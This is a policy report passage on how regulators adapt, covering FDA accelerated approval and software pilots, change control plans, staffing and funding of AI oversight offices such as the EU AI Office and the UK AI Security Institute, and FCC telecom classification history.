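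The programme is designed to allow some failures. If every early approval later proved correct, the FDA would probably be waiting too long to approve drugs. How the agency responded to disappointing trials matters more. It converted 29 of the 46 approvals to regular ones, so at least nine of these drugs got full approval without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Among a wider group of 48 conversions, 29 relied on surrogate measures, which means the FDA often accepted a second indirect measure as confirmation of the first. A drug that delays a tumour's growth may still be worth having, but that isn't the evidence the programme was originally meant to provide.

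The FDA got quicker at removing drugs but slower at converting accelerated approvals to regular ones. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22% of the 46 accelerated approvals ended in withdrawal. Over the study period, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. According to OncLive, the researchers acknowledged that they relied on published data on survival and quality of life, which may have made the drugs look better than they were.

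Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a withdrawal could take under the old rules. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal the next year. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug remained on sale until April 2023. The FDA had the trial result and the legal authority to withdraw the drug, but its procedure took two and a half years.

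Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. This matters because once doctors can prescribe the new drug, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get the older treatment. By the date of approval, the agency must set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months, and they break the law if they don't pursue the trial diligently. To withdraw an approval, the FDA gives notice, offers a meeting with the commissioner and takes public comments, instead of holding a full hearing. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said that the changes let the agency withdraw approvals more quickly. The *JAMA* results can't show whether this is true,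 because they cover only drugs approved years before the law.

### Judging the company instead of the product

Congress designed the rules for medical devices in 1976, when a pacemaker or a scanner stayed much the same for years. But a company may want to make changes every few weeks to an app that detects irregular heartbeats. In July 2017 the FDA began the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could assess a company's methods once and then review each of its products more lightly. Nine firms took part, including Apple and Samsung.

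The FDA's software precertification pilot ended in September 2022. In its report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing powers and that a new one would require legislation.

The FDA's pilot had only nine members because an American agency must by law get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The FDA could also use only one route to authorisation, meant for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market, and few of the nine firms' products qualified. These limits made the test too small to prove much. Any special conditions the FDA set for a product authorised this way would also have applied to equivalent devices from companies outside the pilot. The FDA had no power to require extra data from the participants.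 They volunteered plenty, but each firm measured different things, and the agency found it hard to combine the results into a repeatable method.

A change in the law would not have solved the other difficulties. The FDA started its appraisals without fixed criteria so that it could learn what to look for. It collected 250 indicators and metrics on matters such as complaints, defects and how often a firm had to reverse an update, but the resulting appraisals were too vague to base decisions on. A careful company can still build a product that doesn't work for some patients, and the FDA also found that a favorable appraisal of a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices.

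RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* noted that at least one expert had warned the FDA early on that it lacked authority. The agency spent five years confirming, among other things, a legal problem that an outsider had already pointed out. McCarty (2022), in *FDA's software pre-cert program to advance only incrementally*, reported in May that the bill to renew device fees, the next opportunity to change the law, contained no new authority to regulate software differently. The FDA learned a lot from the pilot about how software companies work, but a regulator planning an experiment should ask its lawyers at the start which results it could act on.

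### Approving an update in advance

Three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power over changing devices, in the same December 2022 law that tightened accelerated approval. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing future changes to the device, how the company will make and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency first proposed the idea for AI-enabled devices in April 2019 and published its final guidance on them in December 2024, 68 months later.

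A hypothetical program flags adults' chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung so that a radiologist looks at those first. When the FDA authorises it, the program finds 90% of collapsed lungs. The manufacturer may retrain the program twice a year on new X-rays, as set out in its plan. Before each release, it must test the new version on 2,000 images never used for training, 200 of which show a collapsed lung. The new version must find at least 180 of the 200, raise no more false alarms than the old one, and do no worse on images from portable machines, which tend to be blurrier.

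The first retrained version finds 186 of the 200, but on portable images it finds 42 of 50, while the old version found 44. Under the plan, the company can't release it, even though it is better overall. The engineers add more portable images to the training data. The next version finds 185 in total, including 45 on portable images, with no extra false alarms. The company records the results, updates the instructions for users and releases the new version without needing to ask the FDA again. It keeps the old version ready in case something goes wrong in hospitals.

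| Proposed change | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new X-rays, when the new version passes every test | Yes |
| Support for another X-ray machine that meets the plan's specifications | Yes, if the plan lists this type of change |
| Use in children | No, because the FDA assessed the program only for adults |
| Detecting pneumonia as well | No, because this is a new medical purpose |
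| Ruling out a collapsed lung without a radiologist | No, because the program would take over a doctor's decision |
| Lowering the pass mark from 180 to 170 | No, because this changes the plan itself |

For the changes it covers, the plan nearly eliminates the regulator's part of the response lag, because officials agree on the test before they know the result. But the FDA has to do the hard work at the start. If it doesn't anticipate that portable machines might be a weak point, the company can release a worse product while following the plan exactly. The test also becomes less informative with repeated use. A company that tries 20 versions on the same 2,000 images will eventually find one that passes partly by luck, so a good plan also requires fresh images.

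### Europe's adaptive pathways

From 2014 to 2016, the European Medicines Agency ran a pilot called adaptive pathways, which tested a way to give patients early access to drugs while companies kept collecting evidence. A company would first seek approval for a small group of patients with few other options, then extend the drug's use as more data came in, including records from ordinary medical care. The agency also involved the national bodies that advise health services on which drugs to pay for, because patients may not get an approved drug if nobody pays for it. It received 62 proposals and discussed 20 of them in detail.

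Unlike the Pre-Cert pilot, adaptive pathways relied on existing law, so the agency could use whatever it learned. The weakness of the adaptive pathways pilot was the evidence to be collected after approval. Critics, including Germany's institute for assessing treatments, objected that the companies' plans for using everyday medical records were vague and that it is hard to withdraw a drug once patients rely on it. The agency acknowledged in its final report that the plans for such data needed work.

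The EU's conditional marketing authorisation, like accelerated approval in the US, lets a company sell a drug before the evidence is complete. The EU authorisation lasts only a year, so the company has to apply for renewal annually and account for the studies it still owes. Accelerated approval does not expire, so the FDA has to start the process of removing a drug. EU officials can still renew a weak drug year after year, but they have to review it each time.

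### Losing staff and leaders

These FDA programmes depend on people who know how to run them. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs, and said the cuts would not affect reviewers of drugs, devices or food. But reviewers rely on colleagues who schedule meetings, manage documents and negotiate with companies. Many experienced staff also took early retirement. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the agency was still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions and that companies were finding the agency harder to deal with. A lawyer she interviewed did not expect the shortages to end soon.

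The effect on review times is harder to establish than the effect on staffing. In June 2025 KalVista said the FDA would miss the deadline for its drug against hereditary swelling attacks because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The approval came about three weeks late. Isolated cases like this don't show a general slowdown. The fee law also gives managers a strong reason to protect the deadlines and let other work slip, as GAO's 2002 findings would suggest. A shortage might then appear first in slow answers to companies' questions, late guidance or less training, which would fit Bilodeau's report. The share of deadlines met might not reveal such a shortage.

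Fees can protect a regulator's budget, but they can't stop a government from dismissing the staff they pay for. Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* article (March 2026) reported that industry negotiators questioned why the FDA's fee-funded payroll spending rose in 2025 despite staff cuts that year.

The agency's leadership has been just as unstable. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in 2026, and Kyle Diamantas took over temporarily in May. The White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post in November, and at the end of that month the health secretary named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Some analysts think the agency will not have a permanent head again during President Trump's term.

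Makary launched a fast-review scheme that promised some companies a decision within one or two months. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported in November that the FDA had quietly shelved it, not long after he left. The agency's plans for using AI also became uncertain after the turnover, as Bilodeau (2026) found in July in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* Meanwhile, the fee programme, which has a statute, a budget and published goals, is going through its seventh renewal on schedule. The contrast shows that a statute helps a routine outlast the person who introduced it. Congress would have to act, or deliberately let the fees lapse, to end them, whereas a new commissioner could drop the fast reviews without telling anyone.

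Former FDA officials on a panel in June saw the agency's losses as a chance to rebuild it in a different form (Vinluan, 2026, *Former FDA Officials*). One of them, Rick Pazdur, once the agency's top cancer official, said the FDA was at a critical juncture.

### Models that need no approval

Deadlines are the hardest of these tools to transfer to AI. A company has to wait if the FDA misses a deadline, but an AI developer sets its own launch date and goes ahead even if the testers haven't finished. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days shortly before its release, faces the pressure that Carpenter and colleagues studied but can't hold up a release by taking longer. A law could give testers a minimum period with each frontier model, say 30 days, without giving them a veto. This would delay every launch a little but would produce better evidence about the risky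 ones.

The principle behind accelerated approval would work without a licence if the law made releasing a model trigger a duty to complete its safety tests. A developer could launch a model while some safety questions remained open, provided that it published a list of the missing tests, a date for each and the name of the person responsible. The *JAMA* results suggest that the tests should already be under way at launch, and that the law should define in advance what counts as an answer so that nobody can substitute another indirect measure. If the results are bad, a developer can switch off or restrict a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot recall an open-weight model, so tests finished after release would be of little use.

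The safety frameworks that laws such as California's SB 53 require describe how a company works, which is also what the FDA's appraisals measured in Pre-Cert. The FDA found that this information could shorten product reviews but not replace them, and an AI regulator has no reason to expect more from safety frameworks. The paperwork rules that caused trouble for the pilot also apply to any American agency that wants to send AI developers a standard questionnaire. Without the budget office's approval, an agency can question only nine companies, which would cover the leading laboratories but not the many companies that build products on their models.

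Change control plans look the most promising for AI. The EU's AI Act already contains a version for high-risk systems, under which a provider that describes a future change in its original assessment can make that change later without a new assessment. The X-ray program's plan lists every permitted use, which nobody could do for a general-purpose model. But a developer could commit to a list of warning signs, such as completing a cyber range that the previous version failed, and agree to notify the regulator and retest whenever an update produced one. Such a plan would have required Anthropic itself to look for the jump in hacking ability between the April and May versions of Mythos Preview, using a test and pass mark it had accepted in advance.

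## Hiring, keeping and renewing expertise

The value of a change control plan for an AI model would depend on the expertise of the officials who check it. If they don't notice that the developer's hacking test gives the model too few tokens to finish an attack, the agreed warning sign will never appear, however capable the model becomes. An AI oversight body therefore needs specialists, and it has to compete for them with the companies it oversees.

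### What an office has to know for itself

An office that oversees general-purpose models needs engineers who can run models and build tests, and statisticians who can tell a real improvement from luck. It needs specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the fields where governments worry most about misuse. It also needs lawyers, investigators who can question a company and read its records, and people who know how businesses use the models.

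Outsiders can supply much of this expertise if someone on the regulator's staff can judge their work. Suppose a contractor reports that a new model solved only four of 40 virology problems. An employee with testing experience would ask how many of the other 36 the model refused to attempt, because a safeguard may have blocked it from answering problems it could solve. Without such an employee, the regulator might record the model as harmless.

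The permanent staff should therefore include an engineer who can rerun a sample of a contractor's tests and a statistician who can question their design. They should also include a security specialist, since AISI's incident in July began inside its own evaluation. Lawyers and investigators belong in-house because they exercise the state's legal powers. The office can more safely rely on outsiders for virology, for knowledge of particular industries, and for large engineering jobs such as building a simulated company network.

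One person for each skill is too few. If every specialist has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, an office with seven skills and one person for each has a 79% chance of losing at least one skill entirely. With two people for each skill, the chance is about 25%. These figures assume that people leave independently and that the office replaces nobody during the year, whereas real offices do replace people, but often slowly.

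### Current staffing

The most quoted staff figure for the EU AI Office, 36, covers only the unit that evaluates advanced models, as Stan reported just before enforcement began. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. The whole office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* count of about 40 for the safety unit in September.

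| Number | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | July 2026 | The evaluation unit |
| About 40 | September 2026 | The AI safety unit, apparently the same one |
| 71 | Start of August 2026 | The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit |
| More than 140 | Before August 2026 | The whole AI Office |
| 160 | Target for 2030 | Probably the staff who enforce the rules on advanced models |

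It is less clear which staff the call for 160 covers. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short article on a Czech AI site, attributes the call to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. The article compares the 160 with the 36, which suggests that both refer to the same team, but it doesn't define either group precisely. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (September 2025) also gives a figure of 160, but as the planned size of the whole office at the end of 2025. The office had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35.

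The EU's AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November that the office wanted 53 more people for new duties, yet the following year Virkkunen still put its staff at only a little over 140. According to Politis, the Commission now expects to add about 40 posts to the two enforcement units during 2027, while Fortune (2026) puts the expansion at 38.

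AISI employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer. On 23 October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a separate laboratory to detect biological threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). ABC News put the budget of the American center, CAISSI, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI spends roughly £60 million a year. The new money would double that budget if spread over two years, or increase it by half if spread over four.

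CAISI's budget also roughly limits how many people it can employ. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The center has also kept losing people. Fortune (2025) covered reported firings in February 2025, when neither the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, nor its parent agency had a permanent leader. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing his paperwork, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The head of the parent agency has since also served as acting director.

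Researchers who value publication have another reason to work elsewhere. By 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had written to White House officials to ask about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its test findings.

New York made its first full-time hire for its AI office on 21 September, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company. He is well suited to setting up registration and reporting, but the office will also need engineers to judge the catastrophic risk assessments that developers will send it each quarter.

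The FCA, the British financial regulator, seems to have less trouble attracting candidates. Hundreds of people applied for two senior AI jobs there in October, one in research on AI agents and the other leading about 70 people who protect the regulator's technology (EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows*). The number of applications is weak evidence of how many candidates could do the work, but it suggests that a regulator with a clear role and a long-established career structure can find applicants.

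### Fifty new people a year

To grow from 36 people in August 2026 to 160 at the end of 2030, the office must add 124 people in 53 months, or 28 a year. If it averages a little over 100 staff and 20% leave each year, it must also replace about 21 people a year, for a total of about 50 hires a year.

More exactly, if *r* is the yearly leaving rate and *T* the period in years, the steady number of hires needed each year is *r*(160 − 36*e*^(−*rT*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*rT*)). The 20% is an assumption, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

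| Assumed share leaving each year | Hires per year | Total hires by end of 2030 | Hires that replace leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | 124 | 0 |
| 10% | 38 | 169 | 45 |
| 20% | 50 | 219 | 95 |
| 30% | 61 | 271 | 147 |

The disputed starting point affects the result less. If the 160 covers both enforcement units, which already have 71 people, the office still needs about 45 hires a year, because many of today's staff will have left by 2030. After it reaches 160 staff, it would still need 32 hires a year to stay there.

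Annual staff turnover near 20% is plausible. The new EU posts are contract positions, and the Commission limits many such contracts to six years. Even if everyone stayed the full six years, an office of stable size would lose a sixth of its staff, or about 17%, in an average year.

New employees also take time to become useful. If that takes six months, the office loses 25 person-years of work for the 50 people it hires each year, plus the time colleagues spend training them. If the leaving rate fell from 20% to 10%, the office would need about 11 fewer hires a year, so an office that can't recruit faster may gain more by making its existing staff want to stay.

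### Eight ways to bring expertise in

The costs and speeds below are rough judgements, since both vary a great deal between governments.

| Route | Cost | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay scale | High and permanent | Slow to create, then months per hire | Pay still falls far short of the laboratories' |
| Direct hiring powers | Low | Weeks to a few months | Favouritism or weak selection |
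| Secondment | Often shared with the home employer | Weeks to months | Divided loyalty |
| Fellowship | Low, sometimes paid by a foundation | Usually one intake a year | Fellows leave just as they become useful |
| Expert panel | Low daily fees | Slow to set up, then days | Too little time for detailed work |
| Contracted evaluators | High per project | Months of tendering, then fast | Dependence on firms that also serve developers |
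| Shared technical hub | Split between agencies | A year or more to set up | Each agency waits its turn |
| The regulator's own use of AI | Low per task, plus checking | Weeks for simple tools | Errors that nobody notices |

Most discussion of hiring focuses on pay. Transformer found EU AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. No public pay scale will close that gap, but a higher one can still help, because some people will accept a large pay cut for public work but not an enormous one. Paying 50 specialists £100,000 more a year would cost AISI £5 million, about a twelfth of its estimated budget.

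Creating a special pay scale can take years. Congress authorised one for cybersecurity staff at the US Department of Homeland Security in December 2014, and the department launched it in November 2021.

Speeding up hiring is cheaper than raising salaries, and it may be more urgent for the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the publication Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while the Commission processed their applications. The Commission hires only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, whereas the UK's AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in many technical roles. Since late 2023, the US government has allowed agencies to use direct-hire authority for several kinds of AI job. This lets them skip the usual ranking of candidates and make offers sooner, but it doesn't raise the salaries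 they can offer.

Slow hiring has also left important posts empty. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, complained when the EU AI Office had gone more than 100 days without a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Both posts were still vacant in September 2025, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December. The office has since appointed Matthieu Delescluse to head the safety unit (MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*) and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser.

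Secondments let regulators borrow people who work elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute (2024) urged the Commission to borrow staff from industry and civil society, as the British institute had done. Someone on loan from a developer has the most current knowledge but expects to return to that developer. The usual safeguard is to keep secondees away from their employer's cases. But the few leading developers are all rivals, so a secondee from one would also have a conflict of interest in cases involving the others, leaving few cases to work on. University researchers and staff of other governments' institutes are safer choices.

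Expert panels provide less labour than their size suggests. Members of the EU's scientific panel serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). If each of the 60 members gave 20 days a year, the total would equal five to six full-time employees. The panel can give the AI Office rare knowledge within days, but it can't run a testing programme.

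A small regulator can hire outside evaluators. In 2025 the EU's AI Office invited bids worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks. Contractors can start with a full team, which the regulator would need years to build. The regulator should own the test code and results so that it can change contractors without starting again.

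Agencies that oversee the same models under different laws can share specialists. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, while the AI Office oversees the underlying models. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. A shared hub could go further by testing each model once for both teams. Merging the agencies would be a bigger step, which has been tried in telecoms.

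AI may be the cheapest source of additional labour. The FCA is automating its supervision of transaction reports from about 9,000 smaller firms, using tools that include a "market first responder agent", and expects this to free supervisors for harder work (EconoTimes). EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* reports that advisers to the European Commission have recommended AI officers by mid-2027 and pilots in two or three volunteer departments by the end of that year. The advisers believe efficiency gains depend on administrative change. An office that uses AI to draft questions or sort incident reports still needs people who can recognise a bad draft. If the tool comes from a company under investigation, the office needs an alternative supplier.

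### Knowledge with a short life

Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI laboratories, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Most of those who joined then and stayed have been away from a laboratory for about three years, and models' time horizons have grown many times over since then.

Some of what a regulator's staff know goes out of date faster than the rest. Staff who test every new model will know what the latest ones can do, perhaps better than many developers' employees. They will know much less about how laboratories now train models, which internal tools they use and where their safety teams take shortcuts. Statistics, experimental design and the ability to question an evasive witness hardly go out of date. An office should therefore hire for these lasting skills and spend its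 training budget on the rest.

Retraining has to be part of the staffing plan, or urgent cases will displace it. Suppose 40 testers each spend three months of every two years at a university, another country's institute or a different team. On average, five of them will be away at any time, so an office that wants 40 at work needs about 46 on its payroll. Staff should return with something their colleagues can use, such as a new test or a written account of how a training method works.

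Rotation between teams also reduces the risk that officials who examine the same company for years grow too comfortable with its staff. In a laboratory experiment published in 2004, the economist Klaus Abbink randomly changed which officials dealt with which companies, and bribery fell significantly. AI testers face subtler temptations than bribes, so the experiment supports rotation only indirectly. If everyone rotated at once, the regulator would lose its knowledge of each developer's systems. If two officials cover a company and only one moves each year, the other can brief the newcomer.

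An organisation can still draw on people's expertise after they leave their jobs. Jade Leung, who helped set up AISI, stepped back from her full-time job as its chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons but became its vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)), so the institute can still get her advice. Someone else still has to take over the daily technical decisions, which will be easier if the institute has recorded its reasons for earlier ones.

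### When officials join the industry

AI oversight bodies depend on the "revolving door", the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it oversees. The EU's safety unit hired Simon Möller from Google, and AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. People also leave regulators for industry. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found that 15 of 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the FDA later worked or consulted for the drug industry.

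Counting how many officials move between regulators and companies doesn't show whether anyone's decisions changed. An official who hopes for a job may go easy on a possible employer, or may be especially thorough, because companies pay well for people who have mastered the rules. Researchers have found evidence of both.

A 2018 study of American patent examiners by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join. The additional patents appeared to be lower quality. This is some of the best evidence of harm, because many examiners handle similar applications, so the researchers could compare their decisions.

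Studies of financial regulators are more reassuring. In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues reported that, among 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the prospect of private jobs was associated with tougher enforcement overall, though they saw some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. In 2014, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi reported that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This fits with the idea that strict rules make expertise valuable, and is hard to reconcile with banks rewarding officials for leniency.

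The public may even benefit after the official leaves. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found in 2017 that American financial firms took less risk after hiring a former regulator. The hire may not have caused the change, since a firm that has decided to be more careful has good reason to recruit someone who knows the rules.

Patent examiners probably differ from trial lawyers because fewer people see their work. A lawyer who wins a difficult case impresses future employers, but when an examiner grants a weak patent, the applicant benefits and hardly anyone else notices. AI oversight involves both kinds of work. Testers gain a reputation by publishing strong results about dangerous models, but few people notice when an official decides not to send a developer a follow-up question. An office should therefore have a second person review decisions to drop a matter as well as decisions to pursue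 one.

AI testers also have unusually few potential employers outside government and universities, and the most obvious are the companies they test. Long bans on joining developers would help protect the office's decisions from bias but discourage the people it most needs from working there. A shorter paid break between jobs is affordable. If ten of an office's 100 staff leave for developers in a year, and each gets six months' pay on a £100,000 salary before starting the new job, the office spends £500,000. The office should also take staff off a developer's cases as soon as they begin job talks with that developer.

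Governments can lose staff to one another too. At least two members of the EU AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. Their expertise stayed in the public sector, but the EU still has to replace them.

### Who pays

Taxes fund most AI testing bodies. This keeps developers' money out of the budget but leaves the budget to politicians, who can be generous, as the British government was in October, or leave a body as short of money as CAISI, the American center. Tax funding also does nothing to protect findings from political pressure. CAISI stopped publishing its research while it was publicly funded.

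Revenue from industry fees can grow with the industry. The FCA already charges the firms it regulates, and the New York department that houses the new AI office recovers its costs in a similar way. The FDA's fee programme paid for more reviewers, but it also created a danger by giving companies a role in negotiating the agency's goals. A legislature can avoid much of that danger by setting the fee by formula and keeping the regulator's priorities out of any negotiation over fees.

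Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however much supervision it needs. Copying that formula for AI would be a mistake, because a developer can lose billions while it builds some of the world's most capable models. A fee based on revenue or on the computing power used in training would work better. The method for setting fees must also be adopted in the correct legal form. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission should have set out its method in a delegated act.

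Fees also arrive too late to fund the setup of an office, which needs staff before it can supervise anyone. The FCA plans to cover the initial costs of its new anti-money-laundering work from an existing levy on business, then charge the firms it supervises (EconoTimes). An AI regulator could similarly rely on taxes until it can collect fees.

Donated resources, such as free computing, fellows whose salaries a foundation pays, and research money, are quick to obtain but the easiest to withdraw. In 2025 AISI launched a £15 million fund for outside research on AI alignment, with partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Donations suit open research, where others can check the results, but they are a poor way to pay for tests of the donor's own products. Foundations can have interests too. In 2023 Politico reported that a programme funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with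 ties to leading AI companies, was paying fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. A public register of donations would let outsiders judge such ties.

The most valuable donation is access to unreleased models, which appears in no budget. AISI can test these models only because developers let it, as its 17 days without access in September showed. Another £120 million can pay for more testers but can't guarantee that access.

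## Evidence from telecom regulators

A regulator with enough money and specialists can still respond badly if the law puts a new product in the wrong category, or if no office is clearly responsible for it. Telecom regulators have struggled with both problems since the 1960s, when computers began to use the telephone network.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has regulated US telephone companies since 1934 as common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms and are subject to price controls, but no agency regulated computing.

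### Telephones and computers

By the mid-1960s, stockbrokers were looking up prices and airlines were taking reservations on distant computers over telephone lines. The FCC opened an inquiry in 1966, three years before researchers linked the first computers of the network that became the internet. The online History of Computer Communications quotes Bernard Strassburg, the official behind the inquiry, who wanted to "for once let a regulatory agency be out in front".

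In its final decision in 1971, the FCC continued to regulate communications but not data processing. If a service mixed the two, the FCC would decide case by case which purpose was the main one. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”*, explains why these rules went out of date so fast. The definitions assumed a large central computer with simple terminals at the other end of the line. Intel introduced the microprocessor in the year of the decision, and terminals could soon process data too. The FCC applied the rules in only two cases.

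The FCC started again in 1976. Its first proposal had three categories, and by its account the industry criticised every element of the definitions. The final version, in 1980, had two. A basic service only moves information from one place to another, and an enhanced service does anything more. Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, uses voicemail as an example. The FCC regulates the call to the voicemail system as a basic service, but it doesn't regulate the system that stores the message, which is an enhanced service.

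The second attempt lasted longer because it depended less on how the equipment worked. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) explains that the first inquiry based its categories on technology and the second on the services offered. A third inquiry, in 1986, kept the two categories and changed only the safeguards. Telephone companies could now sell enhanced services without a separate subsidiary, provided that they followed accounting rules and gave competitors fair access to their lines.

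The FCC is one of the best examples of a regulator with a dynamic capability. It took 14 years to get from its first question to a workable definition, but it revised its own rules twice, with different staff and under presidents of both parties, and each time it kept the parts that had worked.

### Whether the categories built the internet

Oxman, then a lawyer at the FCC, credits the decision not to regulate data services with "explosive" growth. Blevins disagrees, and the dates fit Blevins's account better. A court settlement had barred AT&T, by far the largest telephone company, from the data business since 1956, so the 1971 restrictions on carriers hardly affected it. Hundreds of manufacturers were already in the market for modems and terminals in 1979, the year before the FCC deregulated it.

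Blevins gives more credit to less famous decisions that forced AT&T to open its network. In 1968 the FCC struck down a rule that customers could attach only AT&T's equipment to their lines. AT&T then insisted that customers rent a protective device before connecting other equipment. The dispute lasted until 1975, when the FCC adopted technical standards under which anyone could connect equipment that did not harm the network. Because these standards didn't depend on what the equipment was for, they covered modems that ran at 300 bits per second and, two decades later, those that ran at 56,000.

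According to Blevins, the inquiry still mattered because it gathered information. Businesses sent thousands of pages of complaints about slow lines, high prices and restrictive terms to the FCC, which hired the Stanford Research Institute to summarise them and drew on this evidence in its other cases. AT&T also responded before the FCC had made a rule. In 1970 it cut the minimum charge for a call from three minutes to one, because computers send data in short bursts. An agency can therefore get some results just by asking the right questions in public, even if it eventually writes a poor rule.

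### Broadband changes category four times

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress adopted the FCC's two categories, renaming basic services "telecommunications services" and enhanced services "information services". This gave the distinction a firmer legal basis but made it harder to change. The FCC had rewritten its own definitions in 1980, but after 1996 it could only argue about which of Congress's definitions a new product fitted.

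In the 1990s, most people reached the internet by dialing in to a company other than their phone company, so the phone line and internet access were clearly separate services until broadband combined them.

| Year | How the FCC classified the service | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Internet access as information, high-speed data lines as telecommunications | Different companies usually sold the two |
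| 2002 | Cable internet as information | One company now sold the line and the access together |
| 2005–2007 | Internet over telephone, power and mobile networks as information | The FCC extended its cable decision |
| 2015 | Broadband as telecommunications | A court had blocked earlier rules, and President Obama's appointees held the majority |
| 2017 | Broadband as information | President Trump's appointees held the majority |
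| 2024 | Broadband as telecommunications | President Biden's appointees held the majority |

The practical issue in the last three decisions was net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow down particular websites. A court ruled in 2014 that the FCC could impose net neutrality rules only on common carriers, so it first had to classify broadband as a telecommunications service.

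A change of category counts as adaptation if a new fact about the technology or the market prompted it. The FCC's 2002 decision qualifies, whether or not it was right, because companies had started to sell a combined product. The 2017 and 2024 decisions do not qualify, since broadband in 2017 worked much as it had in 2015, and the FCC voted three to two along party lines in 2015, 2017 and 2024.

The 2015 decision is harder to judge. Early internet providers gave customers their own email and web pages, whereas by 2015 people bought a connection mainly to reach other companies' services, such as Netflix. This change makes the provider look more like a telephone company. Public Knowledge, a campaign group that supports net neutrality, adds that the original distinction between basic and enhanced services relied on the assumption that a regulated transmission service would always exist underneath.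 That assumption no longer held once the FCC classified the combined product as an information service. But these facts were also true in 2017, when the FCC's new majority reached the opposite conclusion.

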